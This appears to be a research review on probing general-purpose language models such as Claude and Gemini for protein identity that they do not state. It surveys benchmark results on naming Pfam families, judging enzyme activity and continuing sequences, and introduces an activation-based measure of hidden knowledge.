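# Probing language models for protein identity they do not state

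## What would it mean for a model to know a protein that it does not name?

Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini learn mainly from text and computer code, but they also accept protein sequences, the strings of letters with which biologists write down proteins. A model that receives a sequence without a name may identify the protein, misidentify it or decline to answer, and often nobody asks it to identify the protein at all. When the model does not give the correct name, can one still determine the protein, its family, its function or its source organism from the numbers the model computes while reading the sequence? Nobody seems to have published a direct test that trains a classifier on these numbers from a general-purpose model. Most of the relevant work studies either the answers such models give or the internal workings of models that read only proteins.

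### Strings, names and families

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. Biologists give each kind a letter, so they can write a protein as a string of letters, and they call each position in the chain a residue. Green fluorescent protein (GFP), which lets a species of jellyfish glow green, has 238 residues. Its string begins MSKGEELFTGVVPILVELDG, and Liberum Bio's *GFP*, a supplier's catalogue page, gives it in full. The order of the letters largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape determines what the protein can do.

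The names come from databases, and UniProt is the largest general one. It held about 246 million sequence records in release 2024_04, before a cut planned for 2025 (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*). An expert has evaluated every entry in one part, Swiss-Prot. Automated systems annotate the other part, TrEMBL, largely by sorting each unstudied protein into a group of relatives and copying to it the name and function that experiments established for a studied member.

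The copying relies on common descent. Proteins that descend from the same ancestral protein are called homologues. Mutations change their letters as the lineages separate, but natural selection tends to remove changes that ruin the fold or the working part, because these usually harm the organism. Some positions therefore hardly vary between homologues, while others drift.

*The Pfam protein families database* (Paysan-Lafosse, Andreeva and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pfam, a catalogue of protein families, turns this pattern into a test of membership. Curators align the sequences of a representative set of members so that corresponding letters line up. From this alignment, software builds a statistical profile (a hidden Markov model) of how likely each letter is at each position and where gaps usually fall. The software then scores a large database of sequences against the profile, and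 every region that scores above a threshold the curators chose for that family joins it. Release 37.0 held 21,979 families, and 76.3% of the sequences in UniProt's reference set matched at least one. A region can belong to a family even if nobody knows what the family's members do. Pfam has many such families, called domains of unknown function (DUFs), and they made up 133 of the 146 families that came out of one recent search.

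### Four levels of identity

A person who asks which protein a string represents may want any of four answers.

| Level of identity | Question | Answer for GFP |
|---|---|---|
| Exact entry | Which database record is this? | UniProt P42212 |
| Family | Which group of relatives does it belong to? | Pfam PF01353 |
| Function | What does it do? | Turns the blue light of aequorin, another jellyfish protein, into green light |
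| Source organism | What does it come from? | *Aequorea victoria*, a jellyfish |

An answer at one level does not settle the others. According to InterPro's *Green Fluorescent Protein*, the alignment behind PF01353 includes both fluorescent proteins and chromoproteins, which have colour but need not glow, so a model can identify the right family and the wrong function. The same page describes a more distant relative, a section of the mouse protein nidogen-1 that folds into the same can-like shape as GFP but has few amino acids in common with it. This section binds other proteins and has no colour. Function can also change when almost all the amino acids stay the same. SWISS-MODEL's *P42212 (GFP_AEQVI)*, a page in a catalogue of protein structures, lists blue and yellow laboratory versions that share more than 98% of GFP's amino acids.

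The exact entry and the organism can be impossible to recover from a protein's sequence. According to SWISS-MODEL, UniProt holds a second record, Q71RY9, with a sequence identical to GFP's, under the bacterium *Azotobacter vinelandii*. That record probably reflects a laboratory construct or a mislabelled sample, since a bacterium is unlikely to have evolved a protein identical to a jellyfish's. However, Phytozome's *Green fluorescent protein-like* does list certain nitrogen-fixing bacteria, a group that includes *Azotobacter*, among the family's sources. Neither a person nor a model could use the sequence alone to tell the two records apart. A claim that a model "knows the protein" should therefore specify the level of identification, such as the family, the organism or the exact entry. The family is the easiest to recover because Pfam computes membership from the sequence itself.

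### From letters to activations to words

A general-purpose model first splits its input into tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is often one token, but a protein string is split into short runs of letters whose boundaries have nothing to do with biology. Figures for the length of those runs are scarce. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, gave protein strings to three Claude models and one Gemini model and asked questions about the proteins. For nearly all of one set of Gemini prompts, they recorded an average of at least two characters per token, but that count includes the English instructions around the protein.

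The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a new vector for every token position from the vector already there and from those at earlier positions. Such a vector is an activation. If h is the activation at the last layer and the latest position, the model gives each token v in its vocabulary the following probability of coming next:

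    p(v) = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_w exp(u_w · h)

Here u_v is a vector that the model learned for token v in training, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

The model's reports about a protein are words produced at that last step. The activations exist earlier, at every layer and every position of the string, before the model has written anything. Each position draws only on the string up to that point, so the activation at GFP's twentieth letter cannot reflect the 218 letters after it, and evidence about the family should build up along the string. While the model is still reading, the most likely next token is usually more protein. A model could therefore carry a lot of information about GFP's relatives because it helps to predict letters, without that information ever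 raising the probability of the word "fluorescent". Latent identity is identity that an observer can read from activations, whether or not the model states it, as opposed to the verbal report the model gives when someone asks.

Protein language models need separate treatment because they cannot name a protein in words. ESM-2, the best-known example, learned by filling in hidden letters in amino-acid sequences. Eris (2026) notes that models of this kind represent sequences well and score mutations but cannot generate sequences. Other protein language models do generate sequences, but their output is still amino-acid letters. The absence of a name such as "green fluorescent protein" from a model's output is therefore not evidence about what it knows. Finding a protein's family in a model's activations shows that a network can extract the family from the sequence, but it cannot show a gap between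 what the model knows and what it reports.

Whether a model counts as naming proteins depends on what it can output, regardless of its training data. Bateman and colleagues describe ProtNLM, a Google model that was trained on about 30 million unlabelled protein sequences and then on labelled ones, and that outputs protein names. UniProt has used it to name more than 28 million proteins previously labelled "uncharacterized". One could reasonably ask whether ProtNLM encodes more about a protein than it outputs.

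### Four kinds of silence

A general-purpose model may not produce a protein's correct name because nobody asked for it, the model answered wrongly, it replied that it did not know, or something stopped it from answering. Mungall and Joachimiak's results include an example of each.

A model may leave a protein unnamed because nobody asked for the name, which can be checked by asking. If the model then names the protein, it was not hiding the name. One test sequence was a version of ASPRV1, a human enzyme that cuts other proteins, with a residue essential to the cutting replaced. The prompt asked about structure and function but did not mention activity. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 volunteered that the residue was missing and the protein probably inactive, while Gemini 4 Neon did not identify the change. Neon's omission is weak evidence of ignorance because the prompt did not ask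 for this information.

When a model names the wrong protein, we can say it knew the right one only if its internal evidence favours the true answer over the one it gave. Given another version of ASPRV1, Neon identified the right family, the aspartic proteases, but named a different member, DDI2, and described DDI2's biology. Even if an observer could read "ASPRV1" in Neon's activations, that alone would not show that the model knew better than its answer suggested, because "DDI2" might be just as readable, or more so. The formal definition of hidden knowledge uses a similar comparison between internal scores and outputs.

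The recorded answer also has to be right. Swiss-Prot names two proteins from the plant *Arabidopsis*, RLK902 and RKL1, as inactive kinases (kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules). All four models' answers matched the name, but a published assay had found both proteins active in the test tube. A probe that read "active" from the models' activations would be marked wrong against the database but might be correct.

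Whether a model says it doesn't know a protein depends on both what it knows and how confident it must be to answer. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon all abstained on AcrIIA17, a protein that blocks a bacterial defence system. Before looking inside a model for the answer, it makes sense to have it guess or choose from a list of options. If its forced choices beat chance, the information was already available through its answers, and the model abstained only because it required more confidence.

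Asking a model whether it recognises a protein is a poor test of whether it knows the protein. On twelve proteins with no close relative among older published structures, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise four, the most of any model tested, yet it predicted structure worst. Opus 5.5 claimed to recognise none, but two graders marked its account of the function correct for four of the twelve. These results are compatible because the question was about recognising a specific known protein, and a model can work out a protein's function without identifying it. The graders, themselves instances of a Claude model, disagreed on four of 36 answers, each time over whether a vague reply was an abstention or an error, so that classification partly depends on the grader.

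Interpreting a blocked answer requires a record of what the software did. Neon was given 272 next-residue questions, each of which involved continuing a string, and one triggered a safety block. That string was a shuffled control, a real protein's letters in random order, so there was no protein to name. Such a block is not evidence about what the model represents, because the activations may be ordinary if the block acts on the output, and there may be none if it acts on the input. Refusals learned in training are harder to identify, because a model can say "I don't know" both when it is refusing and when it does not know the answer.

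### Decodable, used, reportable

Finding a protein's identity in the activations of a model that failed to state it could support any of three claims. Each requires stronger evidence than the one before.

In the weakest sense, a model knows a protein if the protein's identity is decodable, meaning that some outside method, such as a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, can recover it for proteins the classifier has not seen. Decoding can succeed even if the model has not recognised the protein, because the activations encode the letters of the sequence, the letters indicate the protein's family, and a good enough classifier might do the recognising itself.

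A stronger claim is that the model uses the identity, so that changing it would change the later output. Only an intervention can establish this. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and found a pattern for "Soccer" in the activations just before it answered. The pattern might have only recorded a decision made elsewhere, without influencing the answer, so they replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "Rugby", and Claude said rugby. The equivalent test for a protein would be to replace the internal signal for one family with that for another and see whether the predicted residues or the stated function change to match. Anthropic's post also mentions a readout in which a protein's function appeared while Claude read the raw letters of its sequence, but without an intervention, that supports only the claim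 that the function can be decoded.

The last claim is that the model could report the identity, which does not follow from its using the identity. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the part of its activations tied to words it might say. Claude named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The two tasks evidently drew on its knowledge of the language through different pathways. A model could likewise use a protein's family to predict residues without being able to name the family.

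The conditions for "could report" also need to be specified. In Mungall and Joachimiak's tests, Opus 4.6 identified none of 20 substitutions at an essential position in kinases when it ran at low effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before answering. At high effort it identified 18. The two runs also differed in how the authors accessed the model, so effort may not explain the whole change, but one failed prompt does not show that a model is unable to report something.

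### Why proteins make a good test

Claims about which protein a model represents can be checked against databases that were compiled independently of the model and record identity at several levels. Many other claims about what a model represents but does not state have no such external check. For example, if an observer concludes from a model's activations that it suspected a test, no database records whether it did.

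The people running the experiment can also learn very little about the protein from reading the string. In a passage about Paris, neighbouring words point to France, so a method that appears to read the model's knowledge may only be picking up those words. Nothing in MSKGEELFTG, the start of green fluorescent protein, suggests light or jellyfish. Mungall and Joachimiak remark that a person cannot find a domain, a unit of structure within a protein, by reading the residues. Shuffling the residues therefore provides a control that ordinary prose lacks, since it keeps every letter and destroys the order, but the result looks much the same to a person.

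The records themselves contain errors. Mungall and Joachimiak found a membrane protein of 128 residues, from a family of unknown function, that a submitter had named "Glycerol dehydrogenase". A probe for function can't be scored on a domain of unknown function (DUF), because only its family is recorded. Well-known proteins such as GFP are useful for explaining the levels of identity but bad for testing them, because public pages print GFP's name beside its full sequence and a model may have memorised the pair. A fairer test would use obscure proteins whose family is well established.

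## What do language models say about a bare protein sequence?

To find out whether a model has information about a protein that it does not state, we first need its answers to direct questions. The broadest set of answers comes from Mungall and Joachimiak, who in November 2026 put the same questions to Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Neon and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the models to name protein families, judge whether enzymes still worked, predict structure and function, and continue a sequence from a given point. They supplied no tools, so the models could not look up the sequence in a database.

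This restriction may not always have held. The first batch of Claude calls went through a command-line program that adds its own text to each question and may also have attached connections to outside software. In a later check, two enzyme questions sent with the same settings had inputs of 6,413 and 97,813 tokens, most likely because of such a connection. Most of the enzyme questions were repeated with tighter settings, and the verdict stayed the same for 99 of 100 questions with Fable 5.2 and 96 of 100 with Opus 5.5, so outside help is unlikely to explain the enzyme results. These two models' results on families and structures come only from the first batch. Outside help probably doesn't explain those results either, but only repeating the tests would settle it.

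### Naming the family

For the family test, Mungall and Joachimiak drew 45 bacterial and archaeal proteins from the part of UniProt that no expert has reviewed, each with a match in Pfam. They added 15 proteins with domains of unknown function (DUFs) that hardly anyone has written about. Each model had to name the Pfam families in the sequence and mark where each one began and ended. The models then got the same question about a shuffled copy of every protein.

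| Result | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Neon | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled proteins with a correct family | 39 of 45 | 35 of 45 | 20 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Obscure DUF proteins with the correct family | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Correct families among all those the model named | 62 of 70 | 45 of 51 | 23 of 28 | 9 of 40 |
| Shuffled strings to which the model gave a family | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 28 of 60 |

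Pfam lists almost 22,000 families, so a random guess would almost never be right. The three newer models also located the families well within the sequences. When they correctly named a family in the 45 sampled proteins, the stretch they marked and the reference stretch overlapped over 80 to 85% of the length the two covered together.

The shuffled strings rule out the possibility that the three newer models name families from the proportions of letters alone. Those proportions can hint at a family, since proteins that sit in membranes, for instance, contain many water-repelling residues. Shuffling keeps the proportions, yet the three models together named a family for only one of 180 shuffled strings. Opus 4.6 named one for nearly half of its shuffled strings, so a family name from Opus 4.6 is poor evidence that it found anything in the sequence.

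Neon and Opus 4.6 both missed most of the families. Neon named only 28 families across 60 proteins, but most of those names were right. Opus 4.6 answered more often and was usually wrong. The proteins Neon left blank are more interesting for studying activations, because the model may have represented the correct family with too little confidence to name it.

The DUF results need to be interpreted differently because the name of such a family, like DUF3119, is little more than a serial number that nobody could work out from chemistry. A model can give the number only if training has linked it to sequences of that kind, and Fable 5.2 evidently has such links for some very obscure families. A model that can't give the number might still treat the family's members as alike.

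A model can find some features without identifying the protein. Transmembrane helices (coiled segments that cross a cell membrane), for example, show up as runs of water-repelling residues, so a correct remark about membranes is weak evidence that a model knows which protein it is reading. Each of the three newer models found all 74 annotated helices, and Opus 4.6 found 67. The newer models also split some real helices in two, predicting 82 to 87 in total. They reported helices in 12 to 15 of the 60 shuffled strings, but these may not be mistakes, because a run of water-repelling residues can survive shuffling by chance.

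### One changed residue

A model that has only recognised a protein as a kinase could describe what kinases do even if that protein no longer works. To check for this, Mungall and Joachimiak took 20 active kinases and changed a single residue that the reaction depends on. In one version they replaced an aspartate in the loop where the reaction happens, and in another they replaced a lysine that holds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate group. They made the same kind of change at the active sites of 20 enzymes that were not kinases. In a single prompt, they asked which catalytic residues were present, which were missing or replaced, and whether the protein was active.

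Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon called all 20 unaltered kinases active and none of the 20 with the altered aspartate. Of the 60 altered sequences, Fable 5.2 reported the changed position in 57, and Opus 5.5 and Neon in 47 each. Opus 4.6 at high effort reported it in 21, and in 18 of those the change was to the kinase aspartate. That aspartate belongs to one of the best-known motifs in biochemistry, so Opus 4.6 may have learned to check it without being able to find active sites in general.

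The models might also have called any altered protein inactive. A test with 58 decoys checked for this. Each decoy was paired with a protein that had a changed catalytic residue, and had the same type of substitution in the same protein, but at a position with no recorded role. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both called all 58 decoys active. Of the 58 matching proteins with a changed catalytic residue, Fable 5.2 called 3 active and Opus 5.5 called 8 active. Neon was not tested on the decoys. The decoy substitutions avoided some of the other positions that evolution has kept constant, so the test does not show whether the two Claude models recognise catalytic residues specifically or react to an unusual letter at any position that rarely varies among related proteins.

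Memorised descriptions cannot fully account for these answers, because the altered sequences were new and a description of the original would have been of an active enzyme. A model could still have recognised the original and recalled which residues it needs to function, which would be a kind of identification.

The explanations that come with the verdicts are less reliable. When Mungall and Joachimiak replaced glutamate 318 in one enzyme, both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 called the enzyme active and identified the neighbouring glutamate 317 as the essential residue. Fable 5.2 had identified 318 for the unaltered protein, but its answer for the altered one did not indicate that its choice had changed. Throughout the study, the models were as confident in their errors as in their correct answers.

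The answer key was probably wrong in some cases. For an enzyme called YrfG, UniProt places the key aspartate at position 9, but all three newer models placed it at 16. When YrfG was aligned with its relatives, the key aspartate lined up with position 16 in all seven that had experimental support for it. The wrong residue was therefore probably changed in the test, and there was good reason to classify the altered enzyme as active, as the models did. The main scores count these answers as failures.

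Another part of the test is more informative about exact names. It included 20 proteins that Swiss-Prot names as inactive kinases, and the newer models called 18 or 19 of them inactive. In nearly every such answer, the name the model gave for the protein already contained "inactive" or "pseudokinase", so the models had apparently recalled the database name or something close to it. This is good evidence that they can identify some well-documented proteins from sequence, but poor evidence that they worked out from the residues that the proteins were inactive.

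### Right structure, wrong name

Mungall and Joachimiak also used 30 protein structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, released from August 2026 onwards. Twelve distinct proteins among them shared less than 30% of their residues with any protein in the archive from before June 2026. The models had to identify which residues form helices or strands, list pairs of residues that are far apart in the chain but close together in the folded protein, describe the protein's function, and state whether they recognised it.

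On these twelve proteins, the newer models assigned 69 to 76% of residues to the correct category (helix, strand or neither), compared with 57% for the best single-category guess. Between 19 and 37% of their long-range pairs were correct, compared with about 2% by chance. Function was harder to identify, and the graders marked Fable 5.2 fully correct on five proteins, Opus 5.5 on four and Neon on two. Most of the correct answers were for members of large, well-studied families.

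A single mark can hide much about a model's answer. Neon placed the enzyme ASPRV1 in the right family but misidentified it as DDI2, which is wrong if scored by exact name and right if scored by family. The graders marked the answer "partly correct". Neon got 17 of 20 long-range pairs right, against 15 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 did better on helices and strands, with 75% of residues in the right category against Neon's 63%, and also got the function right.

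For NosH, a bacterial enzyme made almost entirely of helices, Fable 5.2 assigned the correct secondary structure to 82% of residues, but labeling every residue a helix would have scored higher. None of the long-range pairs it predicted was correct, and it identified the protein as an unrelated enzyme. Both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 misidentified a computationally designed protease, which has no source organism, as a natural bacterial surface protein with no catalytic function.

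Claims to recognise a protein were as poor a guide to whether the model got its function right within one model as across models. Fable 5.2 claimed to recognise two of the twelve proteins, ASPRV1 and the bacterial regulator MrtR. It got MrtR's function only partly right, while Opus 5.5 got it fully right without claiming to recognise the protein. Four of Fable 5.2's five correct functions were for proteins it did not claim to recognise.

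Eight of the twelve proteins have entries in UniProt, so their sequences were already public. Fable 5.2 correctly suggested that one plant protein removes a small tag called ubiquitin from other proteins, but a preprint had described that protein family eight months before the structure came out. The authors do not know when the models' training data end, so it is unclear whether Fable 5.2 deduced this from the sequence or learned it from the preprint.

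### Continuing the string

Questions about a protein's name or function test both what a model has learned about sequences and what it has learned from text about proteins. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) tried to isolate knowledge of sequences by asking models to continue the sequences of proteins about which almost nothing has been written. The main test used 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins from 167 Pfam families of unknown function. None of the families had a solved structure or more than three papers about it, and none of the proteins had a relative in UniProt that shared 90% or more of its residues.

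Tu cut each protein at five points and asked the model to write the next ten residues, of which only the first counted. The same questions about a shuffled copy served as the control. The measure is the difference between the two:

    gap = % correct on real sequences − % correct on shuffled sequences

Subtracting the score on shuffled proteins from the score on real ones removes what a model can achieve by favouring common residues. Fable 5.2 wrote the correct next residue 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a gap of 45 percentage points. Mungall and Joachimiak later found that crude rules, such as repeating the last residue, are right 7 to 10% of the time on both real and shuffled sequences.

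| Model | Kind | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General-purpose | 45.1 |
| ESM-2, with residues on both sides visible | Protein | 34.6 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General-purpose | 27.4 |
| ESM-2, with only the left side visible | Protein | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 0.9 |
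| Gemini 4 Carbon | General-purpose | 0.9 |

ProGen3 and ProtGPT3 are the fairest comparison because they read a protein from left to right, as general-purpose models do. ESM-2 normally sees both sides of a missing residue, so its low score without the right-hand side mostly reflects an unfamiliar task. Fable 5.2 beat every protein language model Tu ran, even ESM-2 when it saw both sides. Of the 22 general-purpose models in the comparison, only Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards had a gap of more than three points. The gap grew from about 9 points for Opus 4.7 to 15 for Fable 5.1, and grew much faster after that.

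### Was Claude trained on protein databases?

Tu infers from the behaviour of the latest Claude models that they learned from protein sequences at scale. The models succeeded even on families with no papers, so they can't have relied on descriptions of those families. In a wider set of 257 families, some with as few as 20 members, the models did better on larger families, as protein language models do and as expected if they had learned from the members' sequences.

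Memorised sequences would produce the same pattern, so Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and shared less than 50% of their residues with any earlier protein. The latest Claude models still predicted them. If the models' training data ends before August 2026, as Tu states, the models cannot have memorised these sequences and must have learned something that carries over to distant relatives. The models may still have seen other members of the same protein families, so the result does not show that they can handle a wholly new family.

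The evidence is weaker on how the sequences got into the training data. A company could have added a protein database on purpose, or its web crawl could have picked up sequence files by accident. Models from other companies score near zero, which suggests it wasn't an accident, since those companies presumably crawl much the same web. But they may filter out such files, and nobody outside the companies can check.

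Anthropic does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied Tu's conclusion. Its accounts of Claude's protein work concern a different skill. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) attributes that success to "expert-level orchestration of open-source protein design and structure prediction models". A language model could run such software well without having learned any protein sequences. Mungall and Joachimiak had no information about how any of the models were trained and drew no conclusion.

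### A replication with lower scores

Mungall and Joachimiak repeated part of Tu's test with the same prompt, asking 136 questions based on one protein from each of 68 families and two of its cut points. Fable 5.2 got 25% right at low effort and 41% at high effort, against 7% and 12% on shuffled sequences. The gap between intact and shuffled sequences was therefore real, but Tu's figure on the same questions was 58.8%. Opus 5.5 got only 17% and 19% right, against about 40% in the original, and its gap at low effort was too small to rule out chance. Neon and Opus 4.6 had no detectable gap, though Mungall and Joachimiak ran both only at low effort.

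The authors suspect two causes but tested neither. One is the extra text that their command-line program put before every Claude question, and the other is sampling. Suppose a model gives the correct residue a probability of 40% and every other residue less. It answers correctly if it always writes the most probable residue, but it is wrong 60% of the time if it draws a residue at random according to these probabilities. Tu had models write the most probable residue wherever their interfaces allowed it, while Mungall and Joachimiak's setup did not let them choose. If sampling is the cause, the model gave the correct residue the highest probability in many of the cases it got wrong.

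Reasoning may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. At low effort, Fable 5.2 wrote out some reasoning before answering 38 of the 136 questions. It got 58% of those right, against 12% of the rest. However, Fable 5.2 chose when to reason, and may have done so mainly when the sequence was familiar. At high effort it reasoned on every question and got only 41% right, which fits this explanation. In Tu's test, answers without reasoning were as accurate as answers with it.

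The replication added reversed sequences as another control. Unlike shuffling, reversing a sequence keeps every pair of neighbours together. At low effort, Fable 5.2 did no better on reversed sequences than on shuffled ones, so what it has learned seems to depend on the direction of the chain. Opus 5.5's score on reversed sequences fell between its scores on shuffled and real ones.

### Ranking mutations and choosing among options

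Two benchmarks do not need a protein's name. PG-LLM, which Rohit Arora and colleagues first posted as a preprint on bioRxiv in July 2026, tests whether models can rank altered versions of a protein. According to Mungall and Joachimiak's summary, each of its 276 tasks gives a model the original sequence, a description of a laboratory measurement and a list of altered sequences to rank. Most of the measurements come from ProteinGym, an established collection of such experiments. According to HyperAI, a site that reports on AI research, the comparison includes 13 general-purpose models and 95 specialised tools. The best general-purpose model beat most of the tools that work from sequence alone but scored below the leading specialised tool.

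That is a strong result, but the input includes a description of the measurement as well as the sequence. The description can reveal what the protein does, and perhaps which protein it is. A model could then rank changes using general chemistry, for instance by ranking a substitution low if it replaces a tiny residue with a bulky one. PG-LLM therefore shows that models can combine a sequence with a description of its role, but leaves open what they could have recognised from the sequence alone.

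*LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,797 multiple-choice questions on twelve topics, including the reaction an enzyme catalyses, where in the cell a protein is found, and the acidity at which it works best. All the proteins appeared in UniProt after 1 January 2025 and have experimental support. General-purpose models with private weights, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored more than 20 percentage points higher than openly available and specialised models. No specialised protein model averaged above 32%, partly because these models often failed to give a valid answer.

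The age of *LiveProteinBench* limits what it can show about current models. Its proteins, from early 2025, were new to the models Rong and colleagues tested, but the models of late 2026 may well have seen them. Even in 2025, a new database entry could have had close relatives with well-known functions, so a model that hadn't memorised the entry could still have copied the answer from a relative. A rerun would need to use the pipeline Rong and colleagues built to keep adding newer proteins.

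### Why these abilities come apart

Models that did well on one of these tasks sometimes did poorly on another. Neon had no detectable advantage on real sequences when it had to continue them, but it named the family of 20 sampled proteins and rejected every kinase with a changed aspartate. Opus 5.5 beat most of the protein language models at continuing sequences from DUFs, but it named the family of only 3 of 15 proteins from the same collection.

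The gap on next residues for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about three points, but Tu cites a test by Atharv Jayprakash in which it ranked variants of the human enzyme SOD1 as well as ESM-2 did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, GPT-6 models can also design new proteins using only reasoning and general-purpose code. Laboratory tests of GPT-6.2's designs found signs of binding on five targets, though specialised models helped to supply sequences and pick the candidates for those tests. Based on the reasoning the models wrote, OpenAI attributes the ability to knowledge of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. If this is right, a model can do useful work on proteins without having learned the statistics of particular protein families.

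The tasks require different information. To continue a string, a model can use only the residues before the cut, and the family often does not determine the next residue. If members of a family have leucine at some position 40% of the time, isoleucine 30% and valine 30%, a model that knows the family perfectly will still do no better than guessing leucine and being right 40% of the time. To name the family, a model can use the whole string, but it must also know which label goes with the sequence. To judge a mutation, a model must know which residues matter, but it may not need the family's name.

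The tests also differed in how much reasoning they allowed. Tu kept reasoning to a minimum, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 ran at high effort for the enzyme and structure questions and, reportedly, for the family questions. A model that reasons more can write down a short pattern typical of kinases and infer from it that the protein is a kinase. The identity may then first arise during the reasoning and never exist in the activations over the sequence. Mungall and Joachimiak could not see the reasoning text, so their results do not show whether this happened.

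Failure on one task is therefore weak evidence of ignorance. Neon's score on next residues would have suggested that it had learned nothing about protein sequences, but the family names it gave show that it had learned something. The mismatch between tasks is not evidence of concealment, and it does not show that a model uses a separate mechanism for each task. Most of these comparisons involve different proteins and settings, and Neon reasoned on every next-residue question it answered, while Opus 5.5 at low effort reasoned on none. A cleaner test would ask the same model all the questions, using the same proteins and settings.

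### How to ask fairly

Mungall and Joachimiak scored at most one answer per question in each run, and used a single prompt for each kind of test. That is enough to show that an ability exists, but a missing name in such a test says little about what the model could have said. Asking again is the cheapest remedy. If a model gives the right name with probability q each time, the chance that it appears at least once in k independent attempts is

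    1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 10%, a single attempt usually fails, but twenty attempts produce the name at least once 88% of the time. However, a model that tries twenty common families will sometimes name the right one by luck, so a single appearance is not enough to count as a success. The right name should come up more often for the real protein than for the shuffled copy, with the same number of attempts for each.

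The prompts should also vary in wording. "Which Pfam family is this?" requires a catalogue label, but a model that can't recall the label may still be able to answer "What does this protein do?" Asking for five best guesses lets a cautious model like Neon offer names it would otherwise leave out. None of the prompts should mention the organism, the laboratory or the purpose of the experiment, since these details can reveal the answer.

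A multiple-choice question can reveal more, because the model only has to recognize the family, not recall it. With four options, guessing would give about 11 correct answers on 45 proteins, and 18 or more only about 2% of the time. If the true family consists of long membrane proteins and the others of short soluble ones, a model can choose correctly from length and composition alone. The options should therefore come from families with similar lengths and amino acid compositions, and their order should vary between questions. For a DUF, whose number is arbitrary, a better question is which of four other sequences belongs to the same family. A model that answers this correctly but cannot give the number knows something about the family and is missing its label.

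More reasoning effort can help, but it can also produce more false names. On the family test, Opus 4.6 named a correct family for 5 of the 45 sampled proteins in a run at low effort and 7 in a run at high effort. The number of shuffled strings to which it gave a family rose from 5 to 28 out of 60. As with the enzyme questions, effort may not be the only reason for these changes. Judged by correct names alone, the high-effort run would look like an improvement, so the shuffled control is needed at every setting.

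The answers are also hard to score. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding*, found that the usual measures from language processing, many of which count shared words, misjudge descriptions of proteins. If the reference is "aspartic protease ASPRV1", the wrong answer "aspartic protease DDI2" shares two of its three words, while the correct answer "ASPRV1" shares only one. Wu and colleagues propose comparing the biological entities that the texts mention. Such a scorer also has to treat "GFP" and "green fluorescent protein" as the same protein.

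In their work, a system that retrieves information about similar proteins outperformed language models they had specially trained to describe proteins. Tests of general-purpose models should therefore report, as a baseline, the score from copying the name of the most similar labelled sequence. Mungall and Joachimiak did not compare their models with any specialised method, so their scores show that the models beat chance but not how hard the proteins were to identify.

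Each answer then needs a separate mark for the exact entry, the family, the function and the organism, and each mark should distinguish a wrong answer from a missing one. The two are easy to confuse. Mungall and Joachimiak first had an AI agent mark the function answers, but it counted confident descriptions of the wrong kind of protein as abstentions. They discarded those grades and had the two Claude graders mark the answers again, with the name of the model that wrote each answer hidden.

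## How is the gap between what a model knows and what it says measured?

Better questions and fairer marking measure what a model says more accurately, but they cannot show that it knows more than it says. That requires a measure that works on activations as well as answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) offers the most exact one so far. It lists plausible answers to a question and checks how well a scoring method separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from its activations, so the two can be compared directly.

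### Knowledge as a ranking

Since a single answer can change with the wording of the question or the choice of tokens, Gekhman and colleagues consider many answers at once. Let A be the set of correct answers to a question q, including every accepted wording, and let W be the set of plausible wrong answers. A scorer S gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of q according to S is the share of correct-wrong pairs that S puts in the right order:

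    K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| × |W|)

Here a is any answer in A and w is any answer in W. K is 1 if every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and averages about 0.5 if the scores are random. The full definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question.

An external scorer may use only the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens, while an internal scorer may also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer beats every external one:

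    mean K(internal scorer) > highest mean K(any external scorer) + Δ

The margin Δ rules out differences that could easily be chance.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scorers. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks with every extra token, so the second scorer takes its nth root for an answer of n tokens. The third, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token for "correct" when prompted with the question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

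The internal scorer is a correctness probe. It is a linear classifier that takes the model's activation after the model has read a question and a candidate answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. It scores proposed names, whereas other probes predict a protein's label directly. The researchers trained it mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one that the model gave when they sampled more freely. If the wrong answers had come from questions the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to detect unfamiliar questions.

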